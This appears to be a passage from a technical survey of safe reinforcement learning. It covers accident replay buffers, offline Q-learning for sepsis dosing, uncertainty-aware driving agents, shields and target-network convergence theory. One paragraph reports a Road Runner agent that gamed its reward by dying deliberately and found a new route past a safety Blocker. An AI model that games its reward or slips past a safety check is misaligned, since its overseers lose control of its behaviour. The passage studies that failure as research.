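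A simpler method was to rerun the agent from every starting condition that had led to a failure in training. For the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure. It found no failures for one of the five humanoid agents, although random tests later showed that the agent could still fall. That agent had apparently learned to handle the recorded cases without becoming reliable in general. An agent that trains repeatedly on a small set of stored accidents could do the same.

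Uesato and colleagues tested 50 versions of a humanoid agent, saved at different points in training, for 160,000 episodes each. The failure rate rose and fell as training went on, and the final version was not a reliable choice. They suggest that the agents had too few failures in training to learn from. In a separate comparison of 50 versions, 36 had not failed once by the end of random testing, so random tests gave no basis for choosing among those 36.

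### Separate buffers for unsafe transitions

The danger buffer in intrinsic fear supplies data only to the fear model. An engineer can also reserve part of the Q-network's own training data for accidents. If one of the 32 samples in each update comes from a separate buffer of 100 accidents, the network trains on each accident once every 100 updates. That is about 310 times as often as with uniform replay, and it continues until training ends.

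But accidents now make up 3% of the samples, no matter how rare they are in reality. As with prioritised replay, this can make the estimates too pessimistic and the training less stable. The network may also fit those 100 accidents closely and learn little about others.

*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) splits the replay buffer into safe and unsafe parts to counter forgetting. It compares several methods on five simulated control tasks, such as moving a puck to a target without touching a barrier, with five runs of each. STEVE, an off-policy method, kept causing catastrophes after its policy had converged. A version of Saunders and colleagues' method that used STEVE with a split buffer caused significantly fewer. Xu and colleagues credit the split buffer, but this version also had a Blocker that replaced dangerous actions and could reduce catastrophes with any buffer.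 Comparing STEVE with and without a split buffer, changing nothing else, would separate the two effects.

Another of their experiments shows how protection can deprive an agent of data. In one version of the puck task, the agent received no penalty when the Blocker stopped it, so it could learn about the barrier only when the Blocker mistakenly allowed a collision. On average, it did better than an agent that ignored the barrier would have. But its results varied more between runs than those of agents that received penalties, and it never reached the best policy.

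Uesato and colleagues trained humanoid agents with half of every batch drawn from a fixed set of 1,000 demonstrations by another trained agent, which cut the failure rate about fourfold. This is evidence that reserving a share of the data can help. But the demonstrations showed competent behaviour rather than accidents, so the result does not show that reserving accident records would help as much.

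Separate buffers were still in use in October 2026. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with a safety critic, a network that predicts whether the robot will avoid failure for the next H steps. They trained the critic on a fixed ratio of safe and unsafe samples because failures become rarer as the policy improves, and the critic could otherwise forget the earlier ones. They used several critics and gave more weight to the most pessimistic. When the critics predict increasing danger, a filter slightly changes the robot's action.

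After the robot learned on flat ground, Ju and colleagues tested it on flat and uneven ground with random pushes and noisy actions. It succeeded more often than a robot with no filter or one with a filter that considered only the next step. The best value of H was 25 steps, or half a second. Looking 50 steps ahead was harder to learn and made the filter too cautious when the pushes became stronger. This resembles the Cart-Pole result, where a warning five steps ahead came too late.

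The policy learned with PPO, an on-policy method, so only the safety critic depended on old transitions. The main ablation varied H but not the buffers, so the gain in success could come mostly from the filter and the longer prediction rather than from how the critic sampled its data.

### Replaying bad outcomes on purpose

The distortion from replaying accidents too often can make a policy more cautious. Szlak and Shamir (2021), in *Replay For Safety*, designed a replay scheme to do this. With probability v, the learner updates a value from memory instead of from a new transition. When replaying, the scheme favours actions whose rewards vary a lot and, for those actions, the worst outcomes so far.

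Szlak and Shamir proved that tabular Q-learning still converges under this scheme if the replay probabilities converge and the conditions of Watkins and Dayan's theorem hold, including that every action is tried infinitely often. It converges to the correct values for a problem in which bad outcomes are more common than in reality.

In the driving example, continuing towards an obstacle is the only action with a variable reward, so all the replay would go to its collisions. With v = 0.5, their formula turns the 2% risk of a collision into 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 100% = 51%. With the other table entries fixed, the value of continuing falls from 6.04 to about −47, and the vehicle brakes, which is the best policy anyway. But if the true risk were only 0.01%, the learner would still treat it as about 50%, so a vehicle that learned to join a busy road this way might never move.

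Szlak and Shamir tested the method on two small grids. In the first, each risky move gains 100 with probability 60% and loses 100 with probability 40%, for an average gain of 20. Ordinary Q-learning took the risky route to the goal, while the biased version took a slightly longer safe one. In the second, ordinary Q-learning walked along the edge of a cliff, while the biased version stayed further away. Two earlier risk-averse methods each found a safe policy in only one of the grids.

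These experiments show that biased replay can produce more cautious behaviour while reducing average reward only slightly. They do not test forgetting, because a table keeps an action's value until the learner updates it.

### Restoring the true frequencies

The importance-sampling weights from prioritised replay can remove this distortion. In the earlier example, collisions made up 10% of the replayed attempts instead of the true 2%, so a collision would have a weight of 0.02/0.10 = 0.2 and an uneventful pass a weight of 0.98/0.90 = 1.09. These weights correct the estimate from −2.62 to 6.04.

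Uesato and colleagues used the same principle to estimate failure rates. They ran the agent more often from starting conditions with a high predicted risk, then reduced the weight of those results. To estimate the humanoid's failure rate within a factor of three with 95% confidence, they needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. For driving, they needed 750 instead of 11,000. But if the predictor badly underestimates the risk of some starting conditions, a limited test will often give too low a failure rate.

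In training, the weights can only restore the frequencies in the recorded data. If the buffer contains one collision per 1,000 attempts and the true rate is one per 50, the weighted estimate will still be too optimistic. Even if the recorded frequencies are accurate, the restored objective is based on average reward, so a very rare catastrophe counts for little unless its penalty is extremely large.

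### Accidents that never entered the buffer

None of these methods can replay an accident that the agent never had. A fear model, Blocker or safety critic may recognise a new danger if it resembles a recorded one, but Saunders and colleagues saw a Blocker miss one in Road Runner, a game in which a bird runs from a coyote. They counted a death on the first level as a catastrophe. An agent that dies at the right moment can repeat part of that level and score more points than it would on the next. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual ways of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent found a new way, by moving to the top right corner and waiting for the coyote, and its death rate rose almost to that of an agent without a Blocker. Saunders and colleagues presume that the Blocker failed because this position looked so different from the others.

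They then spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the Blocker's training labels and retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

A change in the environment creates a similar gap, because the old records describe different conditions. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, using simulated robots, some of which lost and regained limbs every million steps. Existing methods generally could not both stay within the safety limits and avoid forgetting. Methods that restrict changes to important weights helped only partly. The study used on-policy learners, so it does not show how a replay buffer would perform. Lin's warning about old experience in a changed environment suggests that a permanent store of accidents could sometimes mislead the learner.

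Engineers can fill some gaps by creating dangerous situations in a simulator. Uesato and colleagues trained their driving agents on tracks with sharper turns than those in the original task, which cut the failure probability about 20-fold. Unlike replay, this produced new transitions under the current policy, including failures not recorded under any earlier version. But it covered only a danger the researchers had thought to include.

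## 2017 to 2026: deep Q-learning in driving and medicine

Researchers who apply deep Q-learning to medicine train networks on records of treatments that doctors have already given, because letting a network learn by trial and error on patients would endanger them. Driving researchers can use simulators, where a network chooses its own actions during training and sometimes crashes the simulated car.

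### A replay buffer that never changes

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) used the records of 17,898 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a severe infection that causes organ failure, of whom 2,315 died. Doctors support these patients' blood pressure with intravenous fluids and drugs called vasopressors, but disagree about how much to give.

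The researchers split the records into four-hour windows and described the patient in each window by 48 numbers, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results. Each of the two treatments had five dose levels, from none to the highest quarter of doses, which makes 25 possible actions. The reward was 15 for survival and -15 for death. Smaller rewards and penalties during treatment depended on changes in lactate, a sign that tissues lack oxygen, and in the SOFA score, which measures organ failure.

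The network used a target network, Double DQN and prioritised replay. The records cover at most 72 hours per patient, or 18 four-hour windows, so the 80% of patients used for training supply at most about 258,000 transitions. Training ran for 80,000 updates of 32 samples each, which draws each transition about ten times, close to the eight draws in the original Atari algorithm. Unlike the Atari replay memory, these records never change, so training cannot overwrite a rare event or add a transition that would correct a mistake.

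### Why the maximum favours rare treatments

An Atari agent that overestimates an action's value soon tries the action, and the result lowers the estimate. A network trained on fixed records does not get this correction because it cannot try the action.

Suppose the records contain 500 very ill patients in similar condition, of whom 400 received a high dose of a vasopressor, 98 a medium dose and two no drug. The reward is 15 for survival and −15 for death. With the high dose 60% survive, so its value is 0.6 × 15 − 0.4 × 15 = 3. Without the drug only 40% would survive, so the true value of no treatment is −3. But there is a 16% chance that both untreated patients survived, in which case the value estimated from the records is 15 and the maximum over actions selects no treatment.

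With 25 actions, such an accident can happen in many ways. If ten treatments have two records each and a true survival rate of 40%, there is an 83% chance that both patients survived under at least one of them. Bootstrapping then passes the false value back to earlier windows. Double DQN helps little, because both of its networks learned from the same two survivors. Raghu and colleagues limited the target network's values to between −20 and 20 and penalised estimates outside that range, but a false estimate of 15 would be neither limited nor penalised.

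Offline reinforcement learning, which means learning from fixed data, has several ways to counter this:

- Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) first estimates how often doctors choose each treatment. The maximum then covers only treatments whose probability is at least some fraction of the most common one's. With a fraction of 0.1, a treatment in the example needs a probability of 8%, which rules out giving no drug (0.4%) and keeps the medium dose (19.6%).
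- Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty to the training error, α [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action) ]. The sum over actions depends mostly on the largest estimate, so nearly all of the downward pressure falls on the false 15. The second term raises the value of the treatment that the doctor actually gave.
- Implicit Q-learning computes its targets only from recorded actions, so it never needs a value for a treatment that is missing from the data.

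*medR* (2026) describes BCQ and implicit Q-learning as common safe offline methods, and applies BCQ to 7,501 sepsis patients with the same kind of 25-action grid. These methods are safe only in the sense that they keep the policy close to what doctors do. That is sensible if doctors usually make reasonable choices, but it also hides any better treatment that doctors rarely try. The methods also can't correct for factors missing from the records. If the two untreated patients were already recovering in a way that none of the 48 numbers captured, the network's value estimates would treat their survival as a result of the lack of treatment.

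### Estimating a policy's value without using it

Nobody treated a patient on the advice of Raghu and colleagues' network. They estimated its value from the records with a method known as doubly robust evaluation, which works backwards through each patient's stay:

V = V̂(s) + ρ [ r + γV′ − Q̂(s, a) ]

V̂ and Q̂ are a model's predictions, and V′ is the same estimate for the next window. The ratio ρ is the learned policy's probability of giving the recorded treatment, divided by the doctors' probability. The term in brackets corrects the model's prediction using the patient's real outcome. However, a Q-network always picks one treatment, so ρ is zero whenever the doctor chose another, and the estimate is then just the model's prediction. If the doctor and network agree in 80% of windows, they agree in all 18 windows for only about 2% of patients.

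Raghu and colleagues warn that their value estimates may not be reliable. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support* (2019) reports that their policies could reduce hospital mortality by 1.8% to 3.6%. That figure should carry the same warning, because it is an estimate of what might have happened under those policies to patients whom doctors treated differently.

The researchers relied more on comparing the doctors' doses with the network's. Among patients with medium SOFA scores, mortality was lowest when the two matched. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because doctors may depart from the usual dose when a patient is already doing badly. Among patients with the highest scores, the network's choices differed from the doctors', and matching doses were not associated with the best outcomes. Raghu and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of data and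 advise against relying on the policy for these patients, who are the most likely to die.

Fitted Q evaluation, a newer way to evaluate a policy, trains another Q-network to predict the policy's value from the records. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses this method, with a target network that moves 1% of the way towards the online network at every update. Fitted Q evaluation avoids the problem of ρ and has no maximum that would favour rare treatments. But it is also subject to the deadly triad, so it can be unstable, and its estimates for treatments that the records hardly contain are still guesses.

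### Small design choices and large changes in dose

Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, tested how much a sepsis policy depends on choices that researchers make almost arbitrarily. They trained a Q-network similar to Raghu and colleagues' on 7,956 patients, changing one part of the set-up at a time. Their baseline used one-hour windows, a short-term reward based on the predicted risk of death, and an LSTM (a recurrent network) to summarise each patient's history.

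| Change from the baseline | Effect on the recommended treatment |
|---|---|
| Leave past treatments out of the patient's description | Vasopressor dosing rises by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8, and fluid dosing by 1.7 to 3.1 |
| Four-hour windows | Vasopressors 40% more often; fluids alone 34% less often |
| Reward based on survival time and final condition | High fluid doses more often; in one version, the maximum dose 40% of the time |
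| A GRU, another recurrent network, instead of the LSTM | Fluids significantly more often |
| A different random seed | Similar fluid doses but noticeably different vasopressor doses |

Only the first result has a clear medical explanation. Too much fluid can build up in the lungs, and vasopressors can damage the heart and blood vessels, so a further dose is riskier for a patient who has already had a lot. A network cannot learn this if its input leaves out earlier doses. Without the treatment history, the baseline network recommended a vasopressor at every time point, which Lu and colleagues call obviously harmful. All three earlier deep Q-network studies of sepsis that they examined had left out this history.

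The other changes are more worrying because no one can say which version is right. An LSTM and a GRU serve much the same purpose, but four-hour windows led to more high vasopressor doses with the LSTM and more high fluid doses with the GRU. Time-step size was still a research topic five years later, in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025).

Runs that differed only in their random seed produced policies with different vasopressor doses, so the learned policy was not reproducible across seeds. The policies had similar estimated values, and the estimates gave no evidence that training had failed in some of the runs. The data did not determine a single policy, and the variation was larger with long-term rewards.

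Lu and colleagues compared how often each policy recommended each of the 25 treatments over the whole test set. This measure can miss differences, because two policies could give the same number of high doses to different patients. The instability for individual patients may therefore be greater than the totals suggest.

Lu and colleagues also found that the policies were too aggressive in mild cases and too cautious in severe ones. For patients with SOFA scores below 5, the networks recommended vasopressors five to seven times as often as doctors gave them. For the sickest patients, the networks rarely recommended the maximum doses of both treatments, which doctors commonly gave. In both groups, the recommendations had moved away from the treatments that the records support. Lu and colleagues suggest finding recommendations that policies from many different set-ups agree on, and asking specialists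 to assess only those.

### Driving past an obstructed view

Driving simulators avoid the problem of learning from fixed records, but choosing rewards is still a problem. In *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Isele, Rahimi and colleagues trained Q-networks to cross simulated intersections without traffic lights and compared them with a rule-based method that waits until the calculated time to collision exceeds a threshold.

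With a clear view, the rule never caused a collision, because the researchers had chosen the lowest threshold that prevented them. The best Q-network crossed 28% faster than the rule on average but had seven collisions in 40,000 trials at four simpler intersections. At a busy six-lane road, the network crossed in 98.5% of trials and collided in 0.84%. The rule succeeded in 39%, because it usually ran out of time.

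The researchers then hid some of the traffic behind objects beside the road and made the other cars unable to brake. One Q-network could only wait or go. Another could also creep forward to see more, and a third could change speed at any moment. The rule-based method could also creep forward.

| Length of the obstruction | Rule with creeping | Network: wait or go | Network: wait, creep or go | Network: free choice of speed |
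|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 0% | 29.2% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| 60 m | 0% | 36.7% | 7.1% | 11.1% |
| 90 m | 0% | 27.9% | 3.7% | 13.8% |

The figures are collision rates. The rule avoided all collisions but ran out of time in 12% to 17% of trials, while the creeping network almost never ran out of time.

The rewards explain much of the difference in collisions. Crossing gave a reward of 1, a collision gave −10, and each step of 0.2 seconds gave −0.01. If the same rewards applied in these tests, the creeping network averaged about −0.4 per trial with a 30-metre obstruction, ignoring discounting and assuming that collisions took as long as successful crossings. The rule averaged about −0.8, because it took 17 seconds longer and often timed out. The network therefore scored higher on the measure it learned to maximise, even though it collided in 7% of trials and the rule never collided. If a collision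 had given −100, the rule would have scored higher.

Isele and colleagues also tested networks, without retraining, on intersections they had not been trained on. A network trained on right turns succeeded in 99% of right turns, 70% of left turns across two lanes and 59% of crossings at the six-lane road. Nothing in the network's output showed that its values had become less reliable.

### Ten networks and a fallback action

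An ensemble of Q-networks can show when value estimates are uncertain. In *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020) trained ten Q-networks on overlapping samples of the same experience, adding each transition to each network's replay buffer with a probability of 50%. The vehicle may take an action only if the ten networks give it similar values. If no action qualifies, the vehicle gives way.

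Different samples alone are not enough to produce a useful spread. If every recorded reward is zero, all ten networks can learn that everything is worth zero, and they will agree even about actions that none of them has seen. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this by adding a second network to each member, with random weights that never change:

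Qₖ(s, a) = fₖ(s, a) + β pₖ(s, a)

Training adjusts only fₖ. Suppose β is 1 and the correct value in a familiar situation is 0.8. A member whose fixed part gives 0.3 learns to add 0.5, and one whose fixed part gives −0.2 learns to add 1.0, so both total 0.8. In an unfamiliar situation, the members have not learned to offset their fixed parts, so their totals differ.

Hoel and colleagues measured the spread as the standard deviation of the ten values divided by their mean. In ordinary test episodes this ratio averaged about 0.04 for the chosen action and stayed below 0.15 in 99% of cases, so they set the limit at 0.2. The ratio becomes erratic when the mean is close to zero. Their 2021 study used the variance instead.

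With the limit, no collisions occurred under the training conditions, but each evaluation used only 100 test episodes. By the formula for failure-free tests, the collision rate could still be up to 3%. In one case without the limit, the vehicle braked too late and hit another car, but the spread had risen well before the impact. The researchers explain that training rarely updates the networks for such rare situations, so the networks' random parts still affect their outputs. This is useful when a replay buffer loses rare transitions, because a lack of recent data can itself raise the spread and trigger the warning.

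They then raised the speed of the other cars to as much as 20 metres per second, compared with desired speeds of 8 to 12 in training. Ordinary Double DQN collided. The ensemble with the limit avoided most collisions and used the fallback more often as speeds rose.

An earlier study, *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2020), tested an ensemble of ten networks in a simulated truck. In one test, a stationary car stood in the truck's lane, although every car in training had been moving. The ordinary network braked too late to avoid a crash. The ensemble's average value also favoured keeping speed, so averaging the ten networks would not have prevented the crash. But the spread of their estimates exceeded its limit as soon as the stationary car came within the 200-metre sensor range, and the truck braked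 hard. It needed about 78 metres to stop from 25 metres per second, braking at 4 metres per second squared.

### Uncertain outcomes and unfamiliar situations

Researchers call uncertainty from lack of data epistemic and uncertainty about chance outcomes aleatoric. More training can reduce the spread between networks' estimates, but it can't remove the uncertainty about whether a car is about to emerge from behind a building. Even with no spread, ten well-trained networks can all estimate that an action has a 10% risk of a collision.

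*Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021), the next study from Hoel's group, measured both the range of possible returns that each of its ten networks predicts and the spread between the networks. The vehicle falls back on stopping if either is too wide, but only if it can still stop before the intersection, because stopping halfway across may cause a collision. The researchers trained every agent five times and tested each on the same 1,000 episodes.

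| Agent, tested under training conditions | Collisions | Mean crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| Double DQN | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Ensemble of ten, no limits | 1.5% | 38.0 s |
| Ensemble with ranges of returns, no limits | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| The same, limit on the range of returns | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| The same, limits on both | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

The second limit removed the remaining collisions and added less than two seconds to the crossing time. When the researchers used only the first limit and tightened it until collisions disappeared, the crossing took 71 seconds.

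Tests outside the training conditions raised the top speed of the other cars from 15 to 25 metres per second. Without a limit on the spread, collisions increased significantly. A strict limit kept collisions close to zero, but more episodes ended because the vehicle waited too long. Accepting more of these timeouts to avoid collisions is a good trade-off if waiting at the intersection is safe, but less so otherwise. A fallback treatment for sepsis would be much harder to define, since withholding drugs can also kill.

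The number of networks and the size of their fixed random parts hardly affected collisions under the training conditions, but largely determined how well the ensemble recognised unfamiliar situations. An engineer who tuned the system on ordinary test episodes could therefore choose settings that make the warning useless. Training took 72 hours for the ensemble and 96 for the version with ranges of returns, compared with 12 for a single network.

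A separate test in sparse traffic again shows how the reward can cause collisions. Double DQN drove at full speed past obstructions and collided in 10.7% of episodes. An agent trained to give more weight to bad outcomes slowed down and collided in 0.1%, but took 24 seconds to cross instead of 16. The reward was 10 for crossing and −10 for a collision, with a discount factor of 0.95 per second. The extra eight seconds cut the discounted value of crossing from about 4.4 to 2.9, while avoiding the collisions added only about 0.9, so the faster policy was close to the best one under this reward.

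A low spread also means only that the networks agree. All ten share the same rewards and simulator, so they can make the same mistakes. Both 2020 studies conclude that guaranteeing the safety of a learned policy would be hard and that a real vehicle would probably need a separate safety layer.

### Training the traffic to find failures

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues left the automated vehicle unchanged and trained the surrounding traffic to expose its failures. They used PPO, a policy-gradient method, rather than Q-learning, but faced the familiar difficulty that almost none of the data involve accidents.

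Their solution was to drop every moment when a crash was not a realistic possibility and join the rest together. In a three-lane simulation, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. In one crash, a car cut in front of the automated vehicle and made it brake, which let another car move into its path 2.8 seconds later. Editing removed the 28 uneventful steps between the two manoeuvres, so the reward for the crash reached the first one directly. The same algorithm failed to improve when trained on all the data.

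Aggressive traffic causes far more crashes than normal traffic, so the researchers used importance sampling, as Uesato and colleagues had, to estimate the crash rate in normal traffic. On a two-lane highway, the tested model crashed in 0.32% of 400-metre drives in aggressive traffic, which corresponds to about one in six million drives in normal traffic.

To measure a crash rate p to within 30% with 90% confidence, ordinary testing needs about

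n = (1.645/0.3)² / p ≈ 30/p

drives, or 190 million for this model. Feng and colleagues needed 91,000. The trained traffic also worked for a second driving model without any retraining, which matters because every new version of a policy needs fresh evidence.

In separately reported track tests, a real car running open-source driving software drove on two closed tracks while the system added virtual traffic to what its sensors detected. This method reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, where ordinary testing would have needed more than 20 million.

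The estimate is correct on average only if the trained traffic has some chance of producing every crash that normal traffic could produce. The estimate also depends on the data that define normal traffic. The study varied vehicle movements and road layouts but left out weather and many other conditions.

### Shields, decision trees and bounds

Tests estimate how often a frozen policy fails. Engineers can also surround the policy with checks that rule out particular failures by proof.

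*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, describes a shield that blocks any action that would break a formal rule. The engineer writes the rule and a simplified model of how the surroundings can behave. A program then computes the states from which the vehicle can obey the rule forever, however the surroundings behave within the model. In use, the shield allows only actions that keep the vehicle in those states.

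The truck in the highway study needs 78 metres to stop from 25 metres per second and makes one decision per second. It covers another 25 metres if it keeps its speed until the next decision, so a shield would forbid this once a stationary obstacle is less than about 103 metres away. The proof does not use the Q-values, so it would hold even if training had diverged, but it assumes that the sensors detect the obstacle and that the brakes work as modelled. On a slippery road that limits deceleration to 2 metres per second squared, stopping takes 156 metres, and the shield would act too late. Saunders and colleagues' Blocker, by contrast, could miss a danger even when the sensors worked.

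VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, replaces the Q-network with a decision tree, a series of simple tests such as "is the obstacle closer than 60 metres?". It lets the tree control the system, records the Q-network's action for each state the tree reaches, and trains a new tree on those actions. States get more weight if a wrong action there would do more harm, measured as the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values. In the driving example at the start, this weight is 1.18 for an obstacle and 1.00 for a clear road.

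Each path through a finished tree is a short list of inequalities that leads to one action. Verification software can combine these with equations for the system's motion and check whether any path leads to a failure. The result applies only to the tree, so the engineer has to deploy the tree rather than the original network. The result also depends on the equations being right. If the Q-network underestimates the danger of an obstacle, the tree will copy its choices and give too little weight to states involving that obstacle. Verification would catch the error only if the engineer had specified the relevant property. Bastani and colleagues verified controllers for small problems, such as balancing a pole and a toy version of Pong.

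The third kind of check tests whether sensor errors could change the policy's decision. It replaces each input with a range and computes the range of every neuron's output in turn. If a neuron computes 2x − y, with x between 1.0 and 1.2 and y between 0.5 and 0.7, its output must lie between 1.3 and 1.9. The ranges in the last layer give a lower and an upper bound on each action's value.

Suppose a distance reading is accurate to within 5 metres, and the bounds on the Q-values are 7.1 to 7.9 for braking and 6.0 to 6.9 for continuing. Braking has the higher value for every distance in that range. With a larger error, the bounds might be 6.6 to 8.3 and 5.5 to 7.4, which overlap, and a cautious controller can choose the action with the higher lower bound. The guarantee covers only errors within the assumed range. The bounds also widen from layer to layer, so a large network may fail the check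 even when its decision would not change. More importantly, the check shows that the decision is consistent but not necessarily correct, so a network that had learned from clipped errors to continue towards obstacles could pass.

### Regulation and use in service

Regulators have found it easier to write rules for models that learn from labelled examples. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covered supervised and unsupervised learning and left reinforcement learning for a later edition. The US Food and Drug Administration's final guidance, from December 2024, lets medical device manufacturers seek advance approval for planned changes to an AI model. A sepsis policy whose doses change with the random seed would be difficult to fit into such a plan, because the manufacturer must describe how it will show that each new version is still safe and effective.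 In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, so federal regulators do not approve a driving policy before sale.

None of these sepsis or driving studies put a Q-network into service. Hoel and colleagues mention a few projects in which other researchers moved a policy from a simulator to a real vehicle, and one that trained a policy in a real vehicle for a limited task. Riedmiller's team steered a real car with fitted Q iteration in 2007. These experiments show that the method can control real machinery, but they don't measure how often it would fail over millions of hours.

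The closest counterpart in aviation is ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems that choose warnings for pilots from a table of action values. Its designers computed the table from a model with known probabilities, as in the first driving example, and used neither replay nor a target network. Other researchers trained neural networks to reproduce such a table for uncrewed aircraft, and in 2017 Katz and colleagues proved that these networks had several of the required safety properties. The proofs were possible partly because the networks were small and had few inputs, such as the distance, direction and speed of the other aircraft.

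## 2019 to 2026: what theory proves about target networks

The proofs about aircraft collision-avoidance networks applied to networks that had already been trained. Between 2019 and 2026, other researchers tried to prove that using a target network during training makes the value estimates converge. Most of their theorems assume linear function approximation instead of a deep network. Even in this simpler setting, a target network stops divergence in some problems, only slows it in others, and occasionally causes it.

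### An exact formula for the two-state example

In the original two-state example, where the estimates are w for A and 2w for B and the learner updates only A, a target network slows the divergence without stopping it. A formula shows why this is true for any update period. The target stays at 2γw₀ until the next copy, where w₀ is the weight at the last copy. Each update closes a share η of the gap between w and the target, so (1 − η)^C of the gap remains after an update period of C updates. At the next copy, the weight is

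w = w₀ [ 1 + (2γ − 1)(1 − (1 − η)^C) ]

With γ = 0.9, η = 0.1 and C = 100, the bracket is 1.8, so the weight grows 1.8-fold in 100 updates, compared with 2,200-fold without a target network. But for any step size between 0 and 1, the bracket exceeds 1 whenever γ is above 1/2, however long the period is.

### A case that a longer period cures

Now suppose a learner updates a common state ten times as often as a rare one. It stores their estimates in separate weights, u for the common state and v for the rare one. Each state leads to a further state that the learner never updates, whose estimate depends on both weights. All rewards are zero, so u and v should both be zero. After discounting, the target is 2u + 3v for the common state and −u − 1.5v for the rare one. If an average update closes 10% of the common state's error and 1% of the rare state's, then

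u ← u + 0.1 (2u⁻ + 3v⁻ − u)

v ← v + 0.01 (−u⁻ − 1.5v⁻ − v)

where u⁻ and v⁻ are the target network's copies. Without a target network, the copies always equal the current weights, and in the long run the errors grow by 6.8% per update.

If both weights are refitted completely before each copy, they converge to zero. Starting from u = v = 1, the first targets are 5 and −2.5, the next are 2.5 and −1.25, and every further refit halves both weights. The complete refit lets v, the rare state's weight, become negative, which lowers the common state's target. With ordinary updates, u changes ten times as fast as v, so u's target grows too quickly for v to offset it.

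Real target networks lie between these extremes. The table shows how the error changes in the long run for different update periods.

| Update period | Error multiplies per copy by | Updates for the error to shrink 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | Never |
| 10 | 1.31 | Never |
| 50 | 1.10 | Never |
| 68 | 1.004 | Never |
| 69 | 0.9994 | 800,000 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 4,400 |
| 300 | 0.31 | 1,800 |
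| 1,000 | 0.50 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 100,000 |

Training diverges if the target network is copied every 68 updates or fewer, and converges if the period is longer. To converge, the rare state's weight must move about halfway to its target before the next copy. After 69 updates, the fraction of the distance remaining is 0.99 to the power 69, or just under half. If the rare state were 1,000 times less common than the other state, rather than ten times, the minimum period would be about 6,900 updates. In this example, the rarest data determine how long the target network must stay fixed. Much longer periods waste time, because both weights have already reached their targets.

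### Target networks as partial refitting

Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, treat a whole update period as a single update of the target network. This update partly refits the estimates to new targets. With a period of 1, the method is ordinary TD learning. As the period grows, the method approaches complete refitting, as in Riedmiller's fitted Q iteration.

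With linear approximation and zero rewards, the average update has the form

w ← w + η (J w⁻ − H w)

where w is now a list of weights. H is the covariance matrix of the features in the training data, and it determines how quickly each weight moves towards its target. J describes how the targets depend on the target network's weights. In the example with a common and a rare state, apart from a common scale factor,

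H = [[1, 0], [0, 0.1]] and J = [[2, 3], [−0.1, −0.15]]

with each inner bracket giving one row. The second row is small because the learner rarely updates the rare state.

Ordinary updates are stable, if the steps are small, when all the eigenvalues of J − H are negative. An eigenvalue is the rate at which a matrix stretches errors in one particular direction. Here the eigenvalues are about 0.68 and 0.07, so errors grow. A complete refit multiplies the weights by H⁻¹J, whose eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0, so errors shrink. A period of C updates multiplies them by a mixture of the two:

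(I − ηH)^C + [ I − (I − ηH)^C ] H⁻¹J

Here I is the identity matrix, and multiplying by it leaves the weights unchanged. As C grows, (I − ηH)^C shrinks to zero and only the refit remains. The speed depends on the conditioning of H, which is the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. In the example, the part for the common state shrinks by 10% per update and the part for the rare state by only 1%.

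Fellows and colleagues extend this to neural networks by averaging the corresponding matrices along the line between the current weights and a solution. Their main theorem covers cases where ordinary TD learning diverges. If complete refits always shrink the error near a solution, then partial refits also shrink it when the step size is small enough and the period long enough. Suppose a complete refit multiplies the error by at most 0.85, an ordinary update by at most 1.5, and the step size is 0.1. By their formula, a period of 28 is enough if the smallest eigenvalue of H is 1, and a period of 275 is enough if it is 0.1.

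A test of the idea on Baird's counterexample used a step size of 0.01. The weights diverged with target-network update periods of 1, 5 and 10, though more slowly as the period grew, and converged with periods of 500 or more.

The theorem requires every complete refit to bring the weights closer to the solution, which is stricter than convergence needs. The example with a common and a rare state converges even though its first refit breaks this condition by moving the weights from (1, 1) to (5, −2.5). In the two-state example, every refit increases the error, and no target-update period helps. *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy RL* (2025) also treats TD learning, partial refitting and complete refitting as one iterative method with different ways of rescaling each step.

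### Smaller steps need longer periods

Watkins and Dayan's theorem requires step sizes that shrink towards zero. Fellows and colleagues prove that under such step sizes, a target network updated at a fixed interval does not improve convergence. If TD learning diverges without a target network, it also diverges with one.

The earlier example shows why. The minimum period is 69 with a step size of 0.1, 692 with 0.01 and about 6,900 with 0.001, so any fixed period eventually becomes too short as the steps shrink. The weights barely move between copies, and C small updates with a fixed target have almost the same effect as one ordinary update that is C times as large.

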